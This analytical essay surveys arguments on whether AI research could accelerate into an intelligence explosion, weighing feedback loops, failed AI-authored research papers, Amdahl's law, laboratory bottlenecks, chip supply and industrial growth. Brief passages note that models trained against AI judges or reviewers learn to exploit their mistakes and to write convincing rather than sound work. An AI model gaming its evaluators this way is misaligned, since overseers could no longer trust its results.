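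Systems that train on problems or data they generate themselves also tend to break down unless their designers control them carefully. The model that sets the problems drifts towards a narrow range that earns it rewards, and models trained repeatedly on their own output forget the rarer parts of what they knew. Mixing in outside data helps, but nobody has worked out the minimum amount needed.

Better algorithms may also get more out of existing data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper arguing that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a newer method learns as much from a given dataset as an older one would from a larger dataset. If that continues, data won't necessarily run short. But if Millidge is right that much of what looked like progress in algorithms was really better data, that progress is weak evidence that algorithms can make up for a lack of data.

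### What can stand in for human judgement

Chen and colleagues argue that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgement, and that the quality of the signal limits how far the loop can go. They rank the available signals from most to least reliable:

- **Proof checkers** accept only valid proofs, so a system can run for as long as it likes without accepting a false improvement.
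- **Tests and benchmarks** are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
- **Other trained models** acting as judges are only as good as their own understanding, and a system trained to please them learns to exploit their mistakes.
- **The model's own confidence** costs almost nothing to measure and is the easiest to fool.

In the surveyed papers, the most impressive self-improvement came from the top of this list, though the survey describes this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. In one experiment from the bottom of the list, models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from round to round fell by 55 percent, and the models were mostly rewording what they already had. A single outside check in the third round got them making substantive changes again.

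Anthropic has described choosing research directions as the main work left to people, and Chen and colleagues divide that work into judging proposals and deciding which questions to consider. Judging a proposal resembles the other checking tasks, but models are not yet good at it. Twelve frontier models rated 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. Deciding which questions to consider is different because every signal in the list measures work on a question that has already been chosen. A system could therefore score well on all of them while working on something no longer worth doing.

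The survey also describes a more encouraging case, in which an autonomous system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a model with 30 billion parameters. People had chosen the goal, but the system chose the data and training methods without human help. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were reaching new highs while its outside results stayed flat, and it stopped relying on the internal test. So a system can correct a misleading signal if it has a better one to compare it with.

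### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers cannot be checked automatically. They took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was set up for.

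For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, chips for experiments, full web access and $3,000 to spend on AI use. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to hit errors they could not resolve. The graders also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

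The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulties. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after weak tests on artificial data. It then argued that no approach of that kind could work, which the grader called "a huge leap". It had 110 hours left but never started over. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders gave later, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

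Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup was the problem. This agent found a real-world dataset, an improvement on the first attempt, but it ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

The team admits that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI had done the work. Its core members were also known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Still, the faults were plain enough that a neutral reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too. The study is weaker evidence about newer models. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. Companies have also released better models since.

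Salvaggio uses this study and the survey by Chen and colleagues to argue against recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio compares a system that learns from itself to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where the sound echoes until it turns into noise. The comparison fits a model trained only on its own output. But AI companies also learn from experiments, customers and paid experts, and Chen and colleagues point out that no practical system has to be closed.

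Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that, if AI can recognize bad research before it can do good research, its verdicts could serve as the missing reward for training better agents. They warn, however, that both papers in the study were bad, so the AI reviewers may reject everything.

Chen and colleagues report a test in which AI reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Closer review of the underlying work showed that these ratings were too generous. A model trained to get high ratings from such reviewers might learn to write convincing papers instead of good ones.

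Letting agents choose their own questions has not solved the problem either. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly chose a question and completed a paper on it without research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality.

### When people still do a tenth of the work

Suppose AI can do most of the research but not all of it. A rule from computing gives the resulting limit, the same one that Thorstad applied to the steps of an algorithm. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* traces it to a short paper that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

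1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

If 90 percent of the work becomes instantaneous, the formula gives the tenfold limit from Thorstad's example. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the NeurIPS study's team, apply the same reasoning to AI research. They warn that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would bring only a small overall gain. By the formula, that speed-up would make the whole process about twice as fast if AI could do half of the work, and about nine times as fast if it could do nine-tenths.

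Defenders of the takeoff argument reply that the automated share of research keeps rising. As it rises, the limit on the overall speedup goes from 10 times at 90 percent automation to 20 times at 95 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Amdahl's law therefore limits what a company can gain from the AI it has today, but not how fast the automated share can grow.

Tadepalli builds this reply into a model with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on those tasks. People always do some of the tasks, but an explosion can still happen if both quantities grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up waiting for people to finish their tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour does not grow.

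The more easily other work can replace the human tasks, the less those tasks slow research. For example, a team that lacks good judgement about which ideas to test might test more of them instead. The table shows the maximum research speedup with unlimited AI labour, according to Tadepalli's formula, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if no task can replace another (σ = 0) | Limit at Tadepalli's central value (σ = 0.61) |
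|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 96% | 25 | 3,800 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

The left column applies Amdahl's law. The right column is not a forecast, because the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments when testing more ideas takes the place of good judgement. It does show that the tenfold limit depends on the assumption that people's tasks are completely irreplaceable.

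Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly the human share shrinks. The lengths of 96 METR tasks suggest how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On that basis, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still required people, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 73 percent. Starting from 90 percent automation, one doubling would raise the automated share to 96 percent and a second to just over 98 percent. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software, so with a fixed stock of chips each doubling would take more than nine months.

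In the simulations, capability grew fast enough for an explosion 85 percent of the time, but efficiency did so only 56 percent of the time. Slow progress in making AI cheaper to run was therefore more likely to prevent an explosion than the work left to people.

This result assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. The agents in the NeurIPS study worked for days on difficult engineering but failed at judgements an experienced researcher might make in minutes, such as seeing that a few hand-picked examples prove very little. If that kind of judgement improves more slowly than the ability to do long tasks, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates. Some companies have begun to estimate how much of their research AI leads, which is closer to the right input for the model.

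### Narrow progress

AI progress might accelerate even if AI lacks good judgement about open-ended questions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for progress to accelerate. An AI could keep getting better at speeding up its own training while staying mediocre at work that nobody has good data for.

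This weakens the sceptics' argument from the two rejected papers. If enough progress comes from well-defined optimization, an acceleration could start before any AI writes a good research paper. It might also be much smaller than the one Good had in mind, since his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration could plausibly include other work that is easy to check, such as much of programming and parts of mathematics, so it would still affect the economy, but very unevenly.

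Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect fast progress in efficiency but no intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues leave open whether gains in narrow tasks would eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check. If they did, the share of those tasks that AI can do would also rise, but later.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI has become central to building AI but expects friction to use up much of the gain. He thinks recursive self-improvement requires a loop that needs nothing from outside, yields bigger improvements each time, and loses no efficiency as it runs. He doubts that any of these conditions will hold and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

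Part of the friction is that automated research is narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, but a model with a better score is not always more useful to people. The best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert says over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, but AutoML never changed his job.

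But Lambert's own account shows the automated share rising. AutoML mostly searched for better designs and settings. By 2026, according to Lambert, AI was automating the engineering, and he expected it to take over basic model research next, including small experiments and choices about a model's design. He sees no simple step from there to new kinds of AI. He may be right, but he gives no measurement to support this forecast of where the rise will stop. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. That does not look like linear progress so far, although the pace could still hold steady after a single doubling.

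Lambert considers the limit on parallel work the biggest problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. An AI could assign the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to hit the same limit, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an explosion also requires that better technology raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, and raise it fast enough. Automating a larger share of the work does not meet this condition by itself. Better models could help if they divided up problems more cleverly, explored more varied ideas, or got more done per copy.

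The last friction is that people decide how a company spends its money and chips. Lambert doubts that managers will give AI systems sole control of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. He considers this a small but permanent obstacle. However, managers have already handed over most of the programming, and a company that fears falling behind its competitors has a reason to hand over more.

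## Experiments that must be run in the physical world

Takeoff arguments often rest on the inference that a machine that thinks a thousand times faster will make discoveries a thousand times faster. This follows only if thinking takes up nearly all the time a discovery needs. A biologist spends much of a project waiting for cells to grow, and the cells don't grow faster if the biologist is cleverer.

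### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, named this mistake in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He imagined an AI smarter than people appearing on 12 February 2045 and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He was replying to a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design proteins in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories and, two days later, receives proteins that self-assemble into a tiny machine for building better machines.

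Kelly thinks this story confuses intelligence with work. In his view, nobody could find out how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because most of the data needed does not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell very fast, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

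Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly. He denies only that great discoveries would follow within a day or a year, so his argument is consistent with very fast progress over a decade.

He also gives no evidence that the published data is too thin. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has since learned to predict the shapes of proteins. Finding the shape of a single protein used to take months or years of laboratory work, and AlphaFold learned from several decades of those results. They contained more information than most biologists expected, but AlphaFold could not have made its predictions without them.

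### How much can a mind learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky argued the opposite case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and each change carries one bit of information. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when about four million bits have arrived. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture, which may show objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. The scientists work out much of the physics of another universe from the first three, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

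Yudkowsky argues that human scientists waste most of the information in their data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. In theory, one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty ideal bits could single out one possibility in a million. A photograph contains millions of bits.

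But the story also illustrates Kelly's point. After the first picture, the best minds on Earth think for ten years and still have two rival theories. The first two minutes of the second picture discredit one of them. When the humans later break into the aliens' computer network, they read the aliens' physics papers and use their laboratories to make proteins, so they still depend on experiments and equipment.

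A computational physicist tested the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, which suggests that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A few more frames show that it falls with constant acceleration. After that, extra frames quickly become less informative, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing.

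The video isn't enough to determine why the apple falls. Newton's theory implies that two apples attract each other, but in the video they fall side by side and don't appear to move closer. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the attraction would move each of them by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay gives about a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error.) A light breeze would move them far more. The video would also look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the floor pulled on everything above it.

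To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, enclosed to keep out the wind. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's orbit, which differs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse.

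Some readers replied that Yudkowsky had promised only a hypothesis. One of them argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation, so a superintelligence would consider both from the start. This is a fair reading, but it makes the claim much less useful for a takeoff argument. A scientist can use a good list of hypotheses to decide what to measure next, but somebody still has to measure it before anyone can rely on the answer. The physicist also revealed that the apple and the grass pictured in the essay were computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity.

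Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit of data carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A better reasoner may therefore need far fewer experiments than we do, but it still needs to run those whose results can't be inferred from the data it already has.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, is unusual among people who predict very fast progress because he lists the hurdles. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows from economics the idea that more of one resource may not help when another is missing, as when an air force that has run out of planes hires more pilots. For any task, he proposes asking how much being smarter would help, and how soon, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. In biology, he expects slow experiments, poor data, the complexity of living things and the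 rules for clinical trials to limit these returns.

He still predicts that powerful AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. By his account, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. As evidence, he notes that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that some are made decades after they could have been. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

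CRISPR suggests that a missing idea can delay a field for a long time, a possibility Kelly's account neglects. But Amodei chose the example, and he doesn't show how often discoveries are delayed by a missing idea rather than a missing measurement.

His conclusion is less sensitive to the details than it looks. If new tools account for exactly half of progress and arrive ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, still within his range. This calculation would be too optimistic if the new tools were of little use without more slow work, such as trials.

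Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. Although the rates are about the same, only a few rounds of experiments fit into a single year, because each experiment takes a minimum time and some have to wait for the results of others. He and Kelly largely agree about the first year.

### Where the time goes in a drug programme

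Suppose a drug programme needs eight rounds of laboratory work, one after another, because each round's results determine what to try next. Each round takes two months of thinking, one month of making compounds and three months of waiting for cells and animals to respond. The best compound then spends six years in trials on people. These durations are invented, but they fit Amodei's description, in which experiments take days or weeks in cells, months in animals and often years in people.

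The table shows the months each part takes as the programme improves. Each column keeps the improvements of the columns before it.

| Part | Now | Thinking 100 times as fast | Two rounds instead of eight | A drug that clearly works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 16 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Making | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting | 24 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing on people | 72 | 72 | 72 | 12 |
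| Total | 120 | 104 | 80 | 20 |
| Speed compared with now | 1 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 6 |

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts the top of his range at a hundredfold increase in the speed of thought, but adds that the physical world may respond too slowly for the AI to make full use of it. In this programme, a hundredfold increase reduces 16 months of thinking to about five days but makes the whole programme only 15 percent faster.

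Reducing the number of rounds of experiments helps more. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and choose better ones. It describes a robotic system that performs 1,536 chemical experiments simultaneously, which would take almost thirty years at one a week. With such a machine, a team can test in one round what would otherwise take several, and better judgement can help it skip rounds that would have led nowhere.

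Running more tests at once does not shorten any of them. Researchers who give a drug to 1,536 mice and watch them for a month will not learn what it does to a mouse after a year.

Simulation could replace some of the laboratory rounds, although *Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments would still have to confirm the models. In the third column, even a perfect simulation of cells and animals would save only eight of the remaining 80 months. The other 72 months are spent testing on people, which a simulation could replace only if it predicted the effects on a whole human body well enough for regulators to trust it.

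The best way to shorten the trials is to find a better drug. According to Amodei, much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting such a small benefit takes a large study. As a rule of thumb, halving the benefit quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks drugs that work very well could realistically take about a year from start to finish. With a one-year trial, the imaginary programme takes 20 months and is six times as fast as before.

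Most of this gain comes from better judgement rather than faster thinking. Faster thinking is therefore a weak reason here to expect an AI to make discoveries faster, and better thinking is a much stronger one.

The 20-month estimate is still optimistic. Ageing takes decades, so a one-year trial of a drug against it could measure only early signs, and researchers would first have to establish that those signs predict a longer life. Drugs also fail, and if the programme needs three attempts, each based on what went wrong in the last, it takes five years. Testing three independent candidates at the same time would avoid that delay but require three times as many volunteers.

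### Learning from real use

Experiments can also hurt people, so a society will allow only a limited number at once. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists from the NeurIPS study who expect no intelligence explosion, make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve in a loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because, for safety reasons, each round could be only somewhat larger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organizations, from drug testing to economic policy.

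The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If AI takes much longer, that is probably because it learns less from each hour of driving, and there is no obvious reason why its learning could not improve to the human level or beyond. It adds that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a better learner might extract a lot of knowledge about society.

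Teenagers show that learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades, although they have had more than fifteen years of experience with the physical world before their first lesson. But however quickly a new system learns to drive well, proving that it does takes many miles on the road. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a new system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95 percent confident that it was at least as safe. Ten thousand cars could do this in 300 days at 100 miles a day each. But a cautious society would not let ten thousand unproven cars onto the road at once, so the fleet has to grow in steps, as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

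It is harder to predict how cautious societies will be. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will set the pace, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. It also suggests that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to get around bureaucratic obstacles. That may be true, but superintelligence can't help with hurdles that must be overcome before it exists.

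In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that self-improvement is not their main point of disagreement. They argue that a system cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design, and they think many limits *should* be external. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation. A limit that people choose can slow AI as much as a physical one, but people can also drop it, for example in a pandemic or because they fear falling behind a rival.

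### What slows science and what slows AI research

Mathematics has almost none of these delays. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic posted a five-page paper that month, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces by building a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture two months earlier than Anthropic's paper, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems.

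A proof needs no compounds, mice or volunteers, so nearly all of the work belongs in the first row of the drug table. These results are good evidence that the returns to intelligence are very high when a computer can check the answers. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, where even a flawless proof would apply only to a model of the body.

AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect. Its experiments run on chips, so they can be slow and expensive, but they don't involve waiting for anything to grow. Companies also don't need a regulator's approval to try a new training method on a small model. Kelly's examples are therefore good objections to the claim that ageing would be cured within a week of superintelligence, but they hardly affect the improvement loop itself.

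The physical world still slows AI research in some places. A system for controlling robots needs data from real movements, and new hardware has to be manufactured. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that companies need customers, both to pay for training and to provide data about how models perform in real use. It calls such bottlenecks "structural, not incidental".

That essay imagines AI systems that set out to cure Alzheimer's disease and order a data centre, metals and a fusion reactor from one another. No human has to buy anything, but the cure still has to work in human bodies and comply with human laws. The argument is convincing for the cure but less so for the AI models, because a company with enough money and chips could keep improving them for some time before it needed more customers.

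AI could therefore become far more capable in a year when medicine changed very little. People who judged AI's progress by the number of new cures would notice the takeoff late.

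## Chips, electricity, factories and money

AI research needs chips, though it doesn't need lab mice or human volunteers. A company can improve its software on the chips it already has, but once that stops producing gains, it needs better chips or more of them. Those chips come from other companies' factories, run on electricity that someone has to generate, and cost more than most AI companies earn.

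### From a design to a running chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first decide how to arrange a hundred billion or more transistors. They simulate the design for months, because mistakes are expensive to correct later. A chip factory, or fab, then prints the circuit layer by layer onto silicon discs called wafers, in more than a thousand steps. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. The finest layers require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

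Another factory packages the chip, joining it to stacks of fast memory so data can move quickly between them. The finished chips go into a data centre, which also needs cooling, transformers and a connection to the grid. The times below are rough figures for the mid-2020s.

| Step | Time | What a more intelligent designer could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new chip | 2 to 3 years | Most of it, since the work happens on computers |
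| Making the wafers | 3 to 5 months | Little, though fewer chips might be faulty |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | Little |
| Building a new fab | 2 to 4 years | Planning, but not construction or the wait for machines |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 3 years | Planning, and some of the construction |
| Connecting it to a crowded grid | 3 to 7 years | The engineering studies, but not the wait for equipment |

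Even if the fab, the data centre and the power supply already exist, a new chip might take 30 months: 24 for the design, four in the fab, and two for packaging and testing. If AI systems did the design in two weeks, the total would fall to six and a half months. Faster thinking helps much more here than in the imaginary drug programme, which it made only 15 percent faster. But the first samples of a chip often have faults, and correcting them can require another run through the fab.

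Getting more chips usually takes longer than improving them. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Better planning might have saved some of that time, but crews would still have had to pour the concrete and install the machines, which other companies had to build first.

Money and urgency can shorten some of these steps. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a 100,000-chip data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, by its own account. It used an empty factory building and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It could do this because the building, the turbines and the chips already existed. If every company does the same, they will have to wait for turbines instead.

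### Software, chips or all of industry

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of this chain AI improves. In a software-only explosion, AI improves only the algorithms. In a chip-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full industrial explosion, AI systems and robots also expand production, including fabs and power plants.

A software-only explosion avoids every delay in the table, so the fastest takeoff forecasts depend on it. Its main hurdle is the fixed supply of chips for running experiments and artificial researchers.

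Each round of improvement in a chip-technology explosion takes at least several months, because the new chips have to be fabricated and packaged. A better design also doesn't improve the chips already in use. That would be a serious delay in a slow-growing industry, but it would be a smaller one for AI, because if total computing capacity doubles every seven months, half of it is always less than seven months old.

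A full industrial explosion has to overcome every delay in the table and also needs capable robots, but it removes the limit imposed by a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to think so is that a second factory can be a copy of the first, whereas improving an algorithm again requires a new idea.

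One kind of explosion could also lead to another. If software progress stalled for lack of chips, a company could put its artificial researchers to work on chip design. Evidence against a software-only explosion is therefore evidence that takeoff would be slower, but not necessarily that it wouldn't happen.

### Dettmers on the cost of moving data

Tim Dettmers expects hardware to stop the process much sooner. He asks readers to consider "the physical reality of computation" in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he blames Oxford-style philosophy and the Bay Area's rationality culture for treating hardware as an abstract idea.

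Dettmers starts from the fact that a processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. The energy needed also rises steeply with distance (with its square, according to Dettmers), and only a small amount of memory fits right next to the processor. Making the arithmetic faster therefore helps less and less, because the processor spends more of its time waiting for data.

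Dettmers argues that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. He attributes later gains mostly to features that engineers can add only once. For example, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can roughly double a chip's speed, and switching to 4-bit numbers can double it again. A number needs at least one bit, so the number of bits can be halved at most twice more.

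Dettmers added that each equal step in a model's ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. While chips were quickly getting cheaper, companies could afford these steps without spending much more. Without those price drops, their costs grow exponentially. He concluded that scaling would remain useful for one more year, or perhaps two.

A year later, there is no sign that progress has stalled. The faster progress at Anthropic and the AI proofs in mathematics both came after his forecast. The world's computing capacity for AI has also kept growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

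This doesn't yet refute Dettmers, since his second year runs to the end of 2027. Some of the progress came from better algorithms and training methods rather than larger models, so he could be wrong about AI even if he is right about scaling. The growth in capacity came partly from buying more chips, the expensive kind of growth he warned about.

His argument is more convincing about today's kind of chip running out of easy improvements than about a limit on machine intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses. But nobody knows how to manufacture anything like a brain, and a new kind of computer would have to go through the whole chain in the table.

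### Robot factories in the desert

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, expected AI to overcome the physical hurdles within years. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligent systems would "solve robotics" and that an industrial explosion would follow. He imagined robot factories building more robot factories until they covered the Nevada desert.

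Aschenbrenner did give the supply chain some attention. In the essay's introduction, he describes a scramble for power contracts and electrical transformers, and forecasts that American electricity production will grow by tens of percent by the end of the decade.

In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agreed with Aschenbrenner that AI would soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but she thought he underestimated the limits on energy and data. By her summary, he expected the most advanced models to use 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030. A typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt, and 100 gigawatts is roughly a fifth of America's average electricity output. Aschenbrenner thought about 1,200 new gas wells could supply the fuel.

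Hossenfelder then asked what the robots would build their factories from. The materials would have to come from mines, presumably worked by robots, but the factories that make those robots could not be built without the materials. She argued that nobody can produce far more of one advanced product without also producing more of every component that goes into it. She expected the robot revolution to take "decades at best".

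Ordinary factories can build the first robots, so the circle she describes isn't impossible. Her point about components is stronger, but economists can try to work out how fast all the suppliers could grow together.

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tried to answer it with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why automation matters so much. Suppose a group of industries needs machines and buildings worth 1.25 years of its output, and spends an eighth of its output each year on replacing what wears out. Its growth rate is then

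*g* = (*s* − 0.125) / 1.25

where *s* is the share of output that it reinvests. If it reinvests a fifth, it grows 6 percent a year and doubles in about twelve years. If it reinvests everything, it grows at a rate of 70 percent and doubles in a year. Today's industries can't reinvest everything, partly because they would have no workers for the new factories. Robots would remove that obstacle, because the factories could produce the workers too.

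Binder made a far more detailed calculation of this kind for 402 American industries, using production methods from 2017. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much either. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

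The beginning would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few machine tools to make them with. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. That is too slow for Aschenbrenner's most dramatic predictions but much faster than the decades Hossenfelder expects.

The calculation answers the objection that every supplier has to grow, because it includes the suppliers. It is less convincing about chips, because the tables treat all semiconductor production as one industry and so can't show a shortage at a single company such as ASML. A tenfold rise in the cost of chips is also a different problem from a two-year wait for the machine that makes them. The calculation also assumes AI that can already do all human work, including physical work, so it cannot show where the chips and electricity needed to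 reach that point would come from.

Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, gives a historical reason to take such growth seriously. It describes three periods in which humanity grew exponentially, with a doubling time of about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers, and fifteen years for industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 at the first transition and 67 at the second, so another change of that size would bring it down to between three and twelve weeks. Two transitions are very little evidence for a third, but they show that a doubling time can shorten enormously even though every supplier has to grow as well.

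*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes financing into account and reaches a less extreme figure. Even if earnings from existing robots had to fund all new ones, the number of robots might double in a matter of months. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Outside investment could speed up this growth until it was limited by how quickly factories could build robots.

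*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also looks to biology for signs of how fast machines might one day copy themselves. Some duckweeds, small floating plants, can double their mass in under two days, which shows that physics permits fast copying. Evolution also can't produce something that greatly slows growth at first but speeds it up later, whereas investors can fund it. But duckweed grows from water, air and dissolved nutrients, while a robot needs motors, batteries and chips, and no known machine can make all of these for itself.

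### Turning revenue into chips

Long before any robot factory exists, AI can get more hardware by earning money. Better models attract more customers, and the company uses their payments to buy chips for making still better models.

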